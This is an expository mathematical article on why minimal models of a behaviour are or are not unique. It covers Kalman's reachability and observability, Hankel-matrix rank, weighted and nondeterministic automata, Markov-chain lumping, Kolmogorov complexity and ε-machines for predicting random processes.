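The system is reachable when $\mathcal{R}$ has rank $n$, and observable when $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$. In 1963 Kalman published the central theorem, for continuous time, that a realization is minimal exactly when it is both reachable and observable. He wrote "controllable" for "reachable". Kalman (1968) pointed out in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* that the two properties can differ in discrete time, because a state is controllable if some input drives it to zero. If $A$ and $B$ are both zero, every state is controllable because it goes to zero by itself, but no input can move the system from zero to any other state.

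One direction of the theorem, that a smallest system must be reachable and observable, is easy to prove. If a system is not reachable, its reachable states form a smaller space, which $A$ maps into itself, so one can discard the other states. If it is not observable, one can merge states whose difference never affects the output. $A$ maps each such difference to another such difference, so the quotient is again a linear system. With polynomial rules, as in Sontag's example, merging states can produce a system outside the polynomial class.

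Kalman illustrated the theorem with a circuit whose state consists of the magnetic flux in a coil and the charge on a capacitor. When the coil and capacitor match, the input voltage affects only the sum of flux and charge, and the output current depends only on their difference and on the voltage itself. If the circuit starts at rest, the difference stays at zero, so the current always equals the voltage, as in a one-ohm resistor. The smallest realization of this behaviour therefore needs no state variables, although the circuit has two.

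More generally, Kalman split every linear system into four parts, according to whether each is reachable and whether it is observable, and showed that only the part with both properties affects the response. The other parts can still cause trouble. If an engineer simulates a system on an analog computer and the unobservable part is unstable, noise in the machine will disturb that part, and the disturbance will grow without showing in the output until the machine no longer behaves linearly.

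### The rank of the Hankel matrix

A pulse that arrived $j+1$ steps ago has left the system in state $A^jB$. If no further input arrives, the output $i$ steps from now is

$$CA^i \cdot A^jB = h_{i+j}.$$

These numbers are the entries of the Hankel matrix $H$, with futures $i$ indexing the rows and pasts $j$ the columns. The matrix is symmetric, so the two can be swapped. (With several inputs and outputs, each entry becomes a small matrix, and the same arguments apply.) The formula also shows that $H = \mathcal{O}\mathcal{R}$ if we extend $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ indefinitely. The factor $\mathcal{R}$ maps past inputs to the present state, and $\mathcal{O}$ maps that state to future outputs, so past inputs affect future outputs only through the $n$ numbers in the state.

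The rank of a product cannot exceed its inner dimension, so every realization has at least as many dimensions as the rank of $H$. If a realization is reachable and observable, the two are equal, because $\mathcal{R}$ reaches every state and $\mathcal{O}$ maps different states to different future outputs. The realization is therefore minimal, which proves the other direction of Kalman's theorem. *State-Space Realization* (2008), a set of lecture notes, interprets the rank as the amount of memory of past inputs needed to generate future outputs. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, credits the rank formula to three independent sources: B. L. Ho, Leonard Silverman, and Dante Youla with Plinio Tissi.

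For the recorded response the first three rows and columns are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is the sum of the first two, and neither of those is a multiple of the other. The rank is 2.

### The Ho–Kalman procedure

To find a two-dimensional system, one can use the procedure of Kalman and Ho (1966), in *Effective construction of linear state variable models from input/output functions*. Take a block of the Hankel matrix that already has the full rank, together with the same block shifted by one step:

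$$H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can factor the first block as $H_2 = \mathcal{O}\mathcal{R}$ in any way that has inner dimension two. The first row of $\mathcal{O}$ is $C$, and the first column of $\mathcal{R}$ is $B$. The shifted block contains one more step of the dynamics, so $H_2' = \mathcal{O}A\mathcal{R}$, which gives $A = \mathcal{O}^{-1}H_2'\mathcal{R}^{-1}$.

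The simplest factorization takes $\mathcal{O}$ to be the identity matrix and $\mathcal{R} = H_2$. It gives

$$A = H_2'H_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After a pulse, the state runs through $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,5)$ and $(5,8)$. The output is the first component, which gives the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and the system predicts 8 next.

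The calculation used only the first four numbers, which determine the two-dimensional system. The fifth is a check on it. If the fifth number had been 6, the $3 \times 3$ matrix would have had rank 3, so the smallest system would have had three dimensions. That system would not have been unique, because determining a three-dimensional system in this way takes six numbers, and the sixth could have been anything. Tether's *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data* (1970) gives an algorithm for constructing smallest systems from finite records of this kind.

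Even if a record passes the check, later outputs can still raise the rank, as De Schutter notes. But if the engineer knows that the system has at most $n$ dimensions, $2n$ exact numbers from one experiment are enough. Exactness matters because noisy measurements usually give the matrix full rank. Forty numbers are therefore enough for a system with at most twenty dimensions, whereas the number of strings needed to identify an automaton can grow exponentially with its number of states. The difference comes from linearity, because the response to one pulse determines the response to every other input.

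### What is canonical and what is not

The other obvious factorization takes $\mathcal{O} = H_2$ and lets $\mathcal{R}$ be the identity matrix. It happens to give the same $A$, but now $B$ is the column $(1,0)$ and $C$ is the row $(1,1)$. The two systems have the same response, but their states contain different things. In the first system, the state consists of the present output and the next output if no further input arrives. In the second, it consists of the sizes of two imaginary pulses, one and two steps ago, that would have had the same effect as the entire past. A third version has

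$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \varphi & 0 \\ 0 & \psi \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 1.618, \qquad \psi = \frac{1-\sqrt5}{2} \approx -0.618.$$

Its state consists of two quantities that never affect each other. Without input, one grows by a factor of 1.618 at each step, while the other shrinks and changes sign.

All minimal realizations of a response are related in this way. Given two of them, pair the state that a past input sequence reaches in the first with the state that the same sequence reaches in the second. This is the map $h$ from the proof of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two pasts lead to the same state of the first system, they have the same future outputs, so they also lead to the same state of the second, because that system is observable. The same argument in the other direction shows that the pairing is one to one, and reachability ensures that it includes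 every state. Since states depend linearly on past inputs, the pairing is an invertible matrix $T$. A step without input takes paired states to paired states, and the two systems must also agree on the effect of a pulse and on the output, so

$$\bar{A} = TAT^{-1}, \qquad \bar{B} = TB, \qquad \bar{C} = CT^{-1}.$$

For the first two Fibonacci systems, $T = H_2^{-1}$. The matrix $T$ is always unique, because the past inputs determine which states correspond.

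We can describe the state space without choosing coordinates. Wonham, in *Realization Theory of Rational Transfer Matrices*, starts from all input sequences and treats two as the same when their difference has no effect on the later output. This is the Myhill–Nerode relation again, and Kalman defined a state as one of its classes. The response determines this space and its dimension, how the state changes from one step to the next, how inputs affect it, and how it produces outputs. It also determines the eigenvalues of $A$, here $\varphi$ and $\psi$, which are the same in every minimal realization. It does not determine the axes, and lengths and angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so the response alone does not settle whether one state is larger than another or whether two states are perpendicular.

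Counting parameters supports the same conclusion. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ contain $n^2 + 2n$ numbers, and the choice of $T$ accounts for $n^2$ of them. The remaining $2n$ match in number the first $2n$ terms of the response, which determine the system. In the Fibonacci example, four of the system's eight numbers reflect the choice of axes.

All this assumes that $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay constant. If they vary over time, the change of coordinates may vary too, and Kalman pointed out that one realization of a response can then be stable while another is unstable.

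### Weighted automata

Kalman quoted Moore's theorem on minimal automata beside his own and remarked that both concern the same abstract facts in different mathematical frameworks. Weighted automata, which Marcel-Paul Schützenberger studied in 1961, put the two kinds of machine into one framework. A *weighted automaton* reads a string and returns a number. It has a row vector $\alpha$, a square matrix $M_c$ for each letter $c$ and a column vector $\eta$, and its behaviour is

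$$f(c_1c_2\cdots c_k) = \alpha M_{c_1}M_{c_2}\cdots M_{c_k}\eta.$$

The number of states of a weighted automaton is the dimension of the vectors $\alpha$ and $\eta$. If there is only one letter, the automaton's value on the word of length $k$ is $\alpha M^k\eta$, and these values form an impulse response. A deterministic finite automaton is also a weighted automaton. Its $\alpha$ has a single 1, for the starting state, and its $\eta$ has a 1 for each accepting state. Each row of $M_c$ has a single 1, in the column of the state that the letter $c$ leads to.

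The Hankel matrix now has an entry $f(xy)$ for each beginning $x$ and continuation $y$. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) credits Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) with the theorem that a weighted automaton for $f$ exists exactly when this matrix has finite rank, and that the rank is the smallest possible number of states. Kiefer (2020) proves the theorem in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* by the same factorization as before. If $M_x$ is the product of the matrices for the letters of $x$, then $f(xy)$ is the row vector $\alpha M_x$ times the column vector $M_y\eta$. Two minimal automata for $f$ again differ only by an invertible change of coordinates, but the same change must now work for every letter's matrix.

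The function that counts the *a*'s in a string has a Hankel matrix with infinitely many different rows, one for each number of *a*'s read so far, so a deterministic machine would need infinitely many states to compute it. But every row is a weighted sum of the row that counts the *a*'s in the continuation and a row of ones. The matrix therefore has rank 2, and a weighted automaton with two states is enough.

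The smallest weighted automaton can also be smaller than the smallest deterministic automaton when both are finite. Suppose that each press of a lamp's button moves it one step through the cycle on, on, off, off. A deterministic automaton needs four states. The corresponding rows of the Hankel matrix, for the next four outputs, are

$$(1,1,0,0), \quad (1,0,0,1), \quad (0,0,1,1), \quad (0,1,1,0).$$

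No two rows are the same, but the first and third add up to the same row as the second and fourth, so the rank is 3. The four-state machine is observable as an automaton but not as a linear system, because linear observability also requires different mixtures of states to give different output sequences. An equal mixture of the first and third states outputs ½ forever, and so does an equal mixture of the second and fourth. Every three-state weighted automaton for this lamp has a negative entry in its matrix $M$, because the eigenvalues of $M$ are $1$, $i$ and $-i$, so the diagonal of $M^2$ adds up to $-1$, which is impossible if all the entries of $M$ are nonnegative. Negative entries are harmless here, but they are a problem when the weights are supposed to be probabilities.

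Allowing changes of coordinates also makes some previously non-isomorphic machines isomorphic. Three of the five smallest nondeterministic automata for *a* and *aa* have one accepting path for each string. As weighted automata, which add up the paths, they all compute the function that is 1 on *a* and *aa* and 0 elsewhere. Its Hankel matrix has rank 3, so all three are minimal, and a change of coordinates turns any of them into any other. The other two automata have two accepting paths for *a*, so they give it the value 2.

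*Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses communication to describe what finite and weighted automata have in common. Alice has the beginning of a string, Bob has the rest, and they must compute $f$ of the whole string with a fixed number of messages, wherever the string is cut. If the messages are bits, they can do this for the languages of finite automata and no others. If $f$ takes values in a field, such as the rationals, they may also send numbers, which the recipient can add and multiply but not inspect, since otherwise Alice could encode her entire string in one number. They can then compute exactly the functions of weighted automata. Surprisingly, although the rules allow multiplication, requiring the protocol to work for every cut forces the updates to be linear rather than polynomial. Alice and Bob cannot compute $1/(\text{length}+1)$, so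 no finite-dimensional linear system has the impulse response 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

### Minimization in polynomial time

To minimize a weighted automaton, Kiefer first finds its reachable part. The search starts with the vector $\alpha$, multiplies each kept vector by each letter's matrix, and keeps the result only if it is not a weighted sum of the vectors already kept. An $n$-dimensional space allows at most $n$ such vectors, so with $k$ letters the search ends after at most $kn$ multiplications. Rewriting the automaton in terms of the kept vectors removes whatever is unreachable. Repeating the search from the other end, starting with $\eta$, removes whatever is unobservable, and the result is minimal. The whole calculation takes on the order of $kn^3$ arithmetic operations.

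A similar search decides whether two weighted automata have the same behaviour. It runs on a combined automaton that computes the difference between their values, and the two behave the same exactly when $\eta$ gives zero on every vector kept. If automata with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states behave differently, their values differ on some string of at most $n_1+n_2-1$ letters.

Kiefer compares the minimization to Brzozowski's method, which also works from both ends. The linear version avoids the exponential growth that can occur halfway through Brzozowski's method, because it tracks a subspace of at most $n$ dimensions instead of sets of states. For strings whose tenth letter from the end is an *a*, the Hankel matrix has rank 11, so the linear method reduces the 1,024-state deterministic automaton to 11 states. A nondeterministic automaton also needs 11 states, but the smallest weighted automaton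 has the advantage of being unique up to a change of coordinates.

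## Why minimal models are unique, and which conditions that requires

The uniqueness proofs for automata and for linear systems are two cases of one argument. For each past input sequence $x$, a behaviour $f$ determines the output $f(xz)$ for every continuation $z$. This function of $z$ is the *future response* after $x$, and the map $F$ takes each past to its future response. $F(x)$ is the row of the Hankel matrix indexed by $x$. The states of the minimal machine are the future responses that occur after some past, which together form the *image* of $F$.

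### From pasts to states to futures

Every machine that realizes $f$ splits $F$ into two steps. A map $r$ takes each past to the state it leads to, and a map $o$ takes each state to the future response from that state:

$$\text{pasts} \xrightarrow{\;r\;} \text{states} \xrightarrow{\;o\;} \text{future responses}, \qquad F(x) = o(r(x)).$$

For linear systems, the maps $r$ and $o$ are the matrices $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{O}$, and the equation is $H = \mathcal{O}\mathcal{R}$. A machine is reachable when $r$ is onto and observable when $o$ is one to one.

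The proof in *Automata Minimization* (Colcombet and Petrişan, 2017) uses the fact that the two ends of this diagram are also machines. At the left end, the state is the input sequence so far, and each new input is added to the end of it. At the right end, the state is a future response $g$. The machine outputs $g(\varepsilon)$, and the input $c$ changes $g$ into the function that takes $z$ to $g(cz)$. For the lamp with one button, the left machine counts the presses. The right machine stores an infinite list of what the lamp shows now, after one more press, after two more, and so on. The list starts as off, on, off, on, …, and each press deletes its first entry, so presses can produce only one other list, on, off, on, off, …. These two lists are the image of $F$, and together they form the latch.

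Every other realization lies between the two ends. If it is reachable, some past leads to each of its states, so $o$ maps its states onto the image of $F$. If it is observable, each response in the image belongs to exactly one of its states, so it contains a copy of the minimal machine. If it is both, $o$ pairs its states one to one with the responses in the image. The map $o$ also respects updates and outputs, because the state reached after a further input $c$ responds to each continuation as the old state responds to $c$ followed by that continuation. A machine with both properties is therefore isomorphic to the minimal one. Dropping unreachable states and merging equivalent ones makes a machine with neither property minimal, and Colcombet and Petrişan prove that the order of these steps makes no difference.

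For weighted automata, the machine on the left has one dimension for every word, and the machine on the right consists of all functions from words to numbers. The map between them is linear, and the dimension of its image is the rank of the Hankel matrix.

Goguen (1972) gave the proof in *Minimal Realization of Machines in Closed Categories*, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them. He proved that a machine is minimal exactly when it is reachable and "reduced" (his word for observable), and that any two minimal realizations of a behaviour are isomorphic. *Adjoint machines, state-behavior machines, and duality* (1975), by Michael Arbib and Ernest Manes, likewise factors a total response map through its image, and covers linear, metric and topological machines as well as ordinary ones. Both fields came to share the comparison of a reachable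 machine with an observable one, which produced the map $h$ for automata and the matrix $T$ for linear systems. Arbib and Manes write in *Machines in a Category* that some authors call it the "Zeiger fill-in lemma".

The argument does not require counting states. Goguen applied it to continuous machines whose states form a topological space. These machines still have canonical realizations, although no convenient number measures the size of their state spaces, so "smallest" has no numerical meaning.

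### What the proof requires

The argument relies on four conditions: the inputs and outputs are fixed, each past leads to a single state, responses count as equal only if they are exactly equal, and the class of machines is closed under taking parts and quotients.

Changing the outputs changes $F$ and therefore the minimal machine. If a pilot light comes on whenever the rotary switch is in position 0, and the observer can see it, all four positions have different responses and the switch is already minimal. Inputs must also determine the state in a definite way. A finite automaton has a starting state for this purpose, but the recurrent networks that Grigoryeva and Ortega study receive inputs that extend infinitely far into the past. For these systems they identify a different condition, the "input forgetting property", which roughly means that the effect of the remote past fades away. It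 guarantees that a canonical realization exists and is unique.

Exact equality matters because approximate equality does not sort responses into distinct classes. Suppose two responses count as the same if they never differ by more than 0.1. Then a constant output of 0.1 counts as the same as a constant output of 0 or 0.2, but those two count as different from each other. The 0.1 response could be grouped with either one, and the behaviour does not determine which.

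Closure under quotients fails in Sontag's polynomial example, where merging equivalent states produced a system that was no longer polynomial. Closure under parts can fail too. Arbib and Manes discuss systems whose states form a *group*, which means that one can multiply any two states and undo any multiplication. The update rule is

$$q(t+1) = \Phi(q(t))\,G(u(t)),$$

where $\Phi$ and $G$ respect multiplication. Roger Brockett and Alan Willsky had found that the reachable states of such a system need not form a group, and regarded this as pathological.

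The eight symmetries of a square provide an example. Let $e$ be the symmetry that leaves everything in place, $a$ the reflection in the horizontal axis and $b$ the reflection in a diagonal. The input 1 contributes a factor $a$, the input 0 contributes $e$, and $\Phi$ takes $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $e$. From $e$, inputs can lead only to $e$, $a$, $b$ and $ba$. These four states do not form a group, because $ba$ is a quarter turn and two quarter turns make a half turn, which is not among them. Arbib and Manes in effect avoid this problem by counting as reachable everything the reachable states generate by multiplication, which here means all eight symmetries. In linear systems theory, the test is likewise whether the reachable states span the state space.

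Widening a class of machines can also make the minimal machine smaller. Goguen noted that a linear behaviour may have a simpler realization among *affine* machines, whose rules can add constants. For example, a weighted automaton needs two states to count the *a*'s in a string, while an affine machine needs only one number, to which it adds 1 whenever it reads an *a*.

The right notion of morphism is sometimes less obvious. Some machines write one word while reading another, for example by replacing each *a* with *x* and each *b* with *y*. One state is enough if the machine writes each letter immediately, but a machine that lags one letter behind needs more states to store the letter it still has to write. These extra states have different future outputs, so the ordinary merging of equivalent states does not remove them. Christian Choffrut showed that machines of this kind still have a canonical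 minimal form, which writes each letter as soon as the input determines it. Colcombet and Petrişan recover this result with their factorization, even though these machines do not satisfy the general conditions they use elsewhere. Those conditions are therefore sufficient for a canonical model but not necessary.

### Merging the states of a given machine

The relation $\sim$ compares two states by all their possible future behavior, whereas a *bisimulation* compares them one step at a time. A bisimulation is an equivalence relation under which equivalent states have the same outputs and, on the same input, move to equivalent states. If the machine is nondeterministic, equivalent states must have arrows with the same letters into the same classes. If it moves at random, they must have the same probability of moving into each class. For a deterministic machine, the coarsest bisimulation is $\sim$,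 and Moore's method finds it. Researchers have also extended the idea to the neurons of a network.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell studied the random version in 1960, before the word "bisimulation" existed. A *Markov chain* is a system that moves at random among its states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Kemeny and Snell asked when one can group the states into lumps and still have a Markov chain. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) states their condition as requiring that any two states in the same lump have the same probability of moving into each lump.

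*Software in the natural world* (2024) describes a chain with four states, numbered 1 to 4 here. From 1 or 2 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability, and from 3 or 4 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. The lumps $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ satisfy the condition, and the lumped chain alternates between them. The lumps $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ also satisfy it, but then each step leads to either lump with equal probability. A single lump of all four states works too, but gives no information about the chain. So the coarsest lumping is informative only if one first fixes the outputs that the lumps must preserve.

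With the outputs fixed, there is always exactly one coarsest lumping. Any two lumpings that preserve the outputs and satisfy the condition can be merged by putting two states in the same new lump whenever a chain of states connects them, with each consecutive pair sharing a lump in at least one of the original lumpings. Each new lump is then a union of lumps from the first lumping, and also a union of lumps from the second. Two states that share a lump in one of the original lumpings have equal probabilities of moving into each lump of that lumping, and hence into each new lump. The same is therefore true of all states along a chain, so the new lumping also satisfies the condition and is at least as coarse as both originals. With finitely many states, repeating this merge leads to a single coarsest lumping.

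Wissmann (2022), in *Minimality Notions via Factorization Systems and Examples*, proves the corresponding uniqueness theorem for many types of machine at once, including deterministic, nondeterministic and weighted ones. Finding the reachable states is an easy search for every type. Merging equivalent states quickly is harder, and algorithms as fast as Hopcroft's were not found until 1987 for transition systems and 2003 for Markov chains.

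In this wider setting, the order of removing unreachable states and merging equivalent ones can matter. Suppose the only arrows into two equivalent states come from the start state of a weighted system, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. Merging the two states adds the weights to give 0, which is the same as having no arrow. The merged state is therefore unreachable, although both original states were reachable. If unreachable states were removed before the merge, this new one still has to be removed afterwards.

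### Equal futures without a common quotient

Every machine has a unique coarsest quotient, but it does not follow that every behaviour has a unique smallest machine. An example by Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, a paper about computation in neural networks, shows the difference. It is a Markov chain with seven states:

| State | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | *c* |
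| *b* | 0 | *d* or *e*, each with probability ½ |
| *c* | 0 | *A* or *B*, each with probability ½ |
| *d* | 0 | *A* |
| *e* | 0 | *B* |
| *A* | 0 | *A* |
| *B* | 1 | *B* |

Whether the chain starts in *a* or in *b*, it outputs 0 twice and then either 0 forever or 1 forever, with equal probability. An observer therefore cannot tell from any number of outputs which of the two states it started in. But *a* and *b* cannot be lumped together, because *a* leads to *c*, where the outcome is still undecided, while *b* leads to *d* or *e*, where it is already settled.

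Rosario Freytes finds the coarsest lumping by Moore's method, using transition probabilities in place of arrows. The method starts with two blocks, $\{B\}$ and the set of all states with output 0. The probability of moving into $\{B\}$ is ½ from *c*, 1 from *e* and 0 from the others, so *c* and *e* each split off into their own block. In the next round, *a* splits off because it moves to *c*, and *b* splits off because it moves to *e* half the time. The method then stops, and *d* and *A* are the only two states that share a block.

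If the machine starts in *a*, only *a*, *c*, *A* and *B* are reachable, and none of them merge. If it starts in *b*, five states are reachable, but *d* and *A* merge, which leaves four. The two resulting machines have the same behaviour and the same number of states, but they are not isomorphic, because one tosses its coin on the first step and the other on the second. No smaller machine has this behaviour, because any machine that does needs four different states: one with output 1, one from which a 1 can appear in the next step, one from which a 1 can appear in two steps but not in one, and one from which a 1 can never appear. The behaviour therefore has at least two different smallest machines.

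The factorization proof does not apply because the past does not determine the state. If the machine starts in *b* and outputs 0 twice, an observer cannot tell whether it is in the merged state or in *e*. So there is no map $r$ from pasts to states.

One remedy is to treat a probability distribution over states as the state. The update then becomes a linear function, and the machine becomes a weighted automaton. Its future response from *c* is the average of its responses from *d* and *e*, so *c* and an even mixture of *d* and *e* are the same state under linear observability, and *a* and *b* now merge. This restores uniqueness, but the smallest weighted automaton may contain negative numbers, as it does for the lamp with the cycle on, on, off, off. A hidden Markov model, which generates outputs from hidden random states, can use only actual probabilities.

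Another remedy is to relax the Kemeny–Snell condition. *Strong* lumpability requires the condition itself, which makes the lumped process a Markov chain from every starting distribution. *Weak* lumpability requires only that the lumped process be a Markov chain from some starting distribution. *Software in the natural world* uses the distinction to compare different notions of a self-contained higher-level description. In Rosario Freytes's chain, *d* and *e* cannot be strongly lumped, because *d* leads to *A* and *e* to *B*. But if the chain starts in *b*, it is equally likely to be in either after one step. The lumped process is then a Markov chain that moves from $\{b\}$ to $\{d,e\}$ and from there to *A* or *B* with equal probability. This is the machine that started in *a*, with different names for its states. Weak lumping therefore connects two machines that strong lumping cannot, but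 only for particular starting distributions.

### Machines that may guess

In a nondeterministic automaton a past may lead to several states, so again $r$ is a relation and not a map. Colcombet and Petrişan note that the machines at the two ends of the diagram still exist for such automata, and that what is missing is a suitable way to factor the relation between them. The Hankel matrix shows what goes wrong. For the language that contains only *a* and *aa*, the part of the matrix with 1s in it is

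| Past | followed by nothing | followed by *a* | followed by *aa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *aa* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a nondeterministic automaton for this language, each state has a set of pasts that can lead to it and a set of continuations that can lead from it to acceptance. Any of these pasts followed by any of these continuations is in the language, so the state covers a rectangle of 1s, made up of the rows for those pasts and the columns for those continuations. Every 1 must lie in some state's rectangle, so the number of states is at least the smallest number of such rectangles that cover all the 1s. The rectangles may overlap because one past can lead to several states, whereas in a deterministic automaton each past leads to only one.

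The three 1s for the string *aa* run diagonally from the top right to the bottom left. Any rectangle that contained two of them would also contain a 0, so the automaton needs at least three states, which are numbered 1 to 3 from the top row down. The two remaining 1s are both for the string *a*. The one in the top row can belong to state 1, state 2 or both, and the one in the left column can belong to state 2, state 3 or both. State 2 cannot take both 1s, because its rectangle would then include the 0 in the top left corner. This excludes four of the nine combinations, and the remaining five are the five smallest automata from the first section. The matrix therefore determines how many states are necessary here, but not which states cover the remaining 1s. In general, the smallest number of rectangles that cover the 1s is only a lower bound on the number of states, since some coverings do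 not correspond to any automaton.

Bisimulation does not help either. None of the five automata has two distinct bisimilar states, so each is its own coarsest quotient.

Finding a smallest nondeterministic automaton is also hard. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. An automaton accepts every string exactly when a single accepting state with a loop for each letter can replace it. A minimization algorithm could therefore decide whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every string, and Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1972 that this question alone is PSPACE-complete. Tao Jiang and Bala Ravikumar proved in 1993 that minimization remains PSPACE-complete even if the input is a deterministic automaton. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = PSPACE. Solving it can still be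 worthwhile, because the smallest nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially smaller than the smallest deterministic one.

Residual automata keep some of this saving and restore a canonical form. The continuations accepted from each of their states must form a complete row of the Hankel matrix. Denis, Lemay and Terlutte proved in *Residual Finite State Automata* that each regular language has exactly one residual automaton with the fewest possible states and the most possible arrows. Its states are the rows that are not unions of other rows, where the union of several rows has a 1 wherever any of them does. When the automaton reads a letter, it can move from the row of a past to any of these rows that has 1s only where the row of the past extended by that letter does.

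In the language of strings whose tenth letter from the end is an *a*, the row of a past depends on which of its last ten letters are *a*'s. If several are, the row is the union of the rows for pasts with only one of those *a*'s. Only eleven rows are not unions of others: ten for pasts with a single *a* among their last ten letters, and one for pasts with none. The canonical residual automaton therefore has 11 states, and no nondeterministic automaton for this language has fewer.

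The condition about arrows is necessary. Two of the five automata for *a* and *aa* are residual: the deterministic one and the one that adds a shortcut from state 1 to state 3. Both have the same three rows as states, so counting states does not distinguish them. The canonical automaton is the one with the shortcut.

The canonical residual automaton is never smaller than the smallest nondeterministic automaton and never larger than the smallest deterministic one, as Tamm (2015) summarizes in *Generalization of the double-reversal*. Denis and colleagues found languages for which it saves no states over the smallest deterministic automaton, although some nondeterministic automaton is exponentially smaller. Latteux, Roos and Terlutte (2008) described a family of languages for which it is a smallest nondeterministic automaton. These languages have a residual automaton whose reversal is also residual,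 and their canonical residual automaton contains every other smallest nondeterministic automaton as a part.

### Shortest programs

Computer programs form a much wider class. If size means the length of a program's text, every computable behaviour has a shortest program, because lengths are whole numbers, but there may be more than one. In a language where `x+y` is a shortest program for adding two inputs, `y+x` is equally short. The shortest program may also be entirely different in another programming language.

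No algorithm can find, for every string, a shortest program that prints it. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program that goes through all strings in order, finds a shortest program for each, and stops at the first string whose shortest program has more than a billion characters. It then prints that string. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a billion characters or fewer. Our program has a fixed length, apart from the ten digits of 1,000,000,000. If the fixed part is longer than a billion characters, we can choose a larger limit, which adds only a few digits. Our program is then shorter than the limit but prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, after Andrei Kolmogorov, and by the same argument no algorithm can compute it.

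The factorization proof still works for programs, but it minimizes the number of states rather than the length of the program. A deterministic program with unlimited memory is a machine whose states are its possible memory contents. Its behaviour has a minimal machine that is unique up to isomorphism, possibly with infinitely many states. Merging equivalent states need not shorten the program, and there may be no algorithm for doing it. For example, a lamp could store a program in its memory, run one more step of it at each press of a button, and light up permanently when the program halts. All memory contents whose program never halts are equivalent, since the lamp stays dark however often the button is pressed. An algorithm that recognized them would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

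## Smallest models that predict a random process

When a machine moves at random, the past may not determine its state, and the factorization proof of uniqueness then fails. But the past does determine the probability of every continuation. If we take these probabilities together as the future response, each past has exactly one response, and the Myhill–Nerode construction works as before. It produces the smallest model that can predict the process, though a model that only has to generate the process can be much smaller.

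### Histories with the same future probabilities

Take a process that emits one symbol after another. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent when they give the same probability to every continuation:

$$x \sim x' \quad\text{when}\quad P(z \mid x) = P(z \mid x') \ \text{ for every finite string } z.$$

James Crutchfield and Karl Young called the classes of this relation *causal states* in 1989. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, they started from Nerode's equivalence for automata. The states are "causal" only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. For this reason, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) prefer the term "predictive states" in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*. They also list many independent inventions of essentially the same idea, going back to 1971.

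The machine whose states are these classes is the *ε-machine*. From the class $[x]$ it emits the symbol $c$ with probability $P(c \mid x)$ and moves to $[xc]$. The move does not depend on which history represents the class, because

$$P(cz \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(z \mid xc).$$

If $x$ and $x'$ give the same left side and the same nonzero first factor, they also give the same second factor. So the present state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state, a property called *unifilarity*. An ε-machine is in effect a deterministic automaton with probabilities on its arrows.

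Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give several small examples. Repeated tosses of a biased coin have one predictive state, because past tosses don't affect later ones. The "golden mean process" never emits two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has two predictive states, one for each possible last symbol. The "even process" emits 1s only in blocks of even length between 0s. After an even number of 1s since the last 0, both symbols are equally likely, and after an odd number the next symbol must be 1. It also has two predictive states, but no fixed number of recent symbols always identifies the current one, because if those symbols are all 1s, the number of 1s since the last 0 could be even or odd.

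These counts apply to an observer who has seen an infinitely long past. An observer who has just started watching may need extra states. For the even process, the chance that the first symbol is a 0 is ⅓. If the first symbol is a 1, the chance that the next is a 0 falls to ¼, and the chance of a 0 keeps alternating between these two values for as long as only 1s appear. After the first 0, the observer always knows the state.

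### Why no smaller predictor exists

*Computational Mechanics* compares different ways of sorting pasts into classes by how much uncertainty, measured as entropy, remains about the future when only the class is known. No sorting leaves less uncertainty than knowing the complete past does, and sorting by predictive state leaves the same amount as knowing the complete past.

A sorting that merges two predictive states always predicts worse than the complete past. In the golden mean process, an observer who ignores the last symbol always gives a 0 the probability ⅓, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol. An observer who remembers it has one bit of uncertainty after a 1 and none after a 0. Since two thirds of the symbols are 1s, the average is 0.667 bits. In general, a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than those distributions have on average. A sorting that predicts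 as well as the complete past can therefore split predictive states but cannot merge them, except perhaps on a set of pasts with probability zero.

The predictive states are universal in the sense of the first section, because every equally good sorting maps onto them. Such a map cannot increase entropy, so the predictive states also take the fewest bits to store. Rosas and colleagues note that the predictive model with the fewest states also has the least entropy.

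The entropy of the predictive states, called the *statistical complexity* of the process, can exceed the information that the past contains about the future. The golden mean process has a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, but its past and future share only about 0.25 bits. A predictor must store whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1, but this often can't be inferred from the future because a 1 can follow either symbol.

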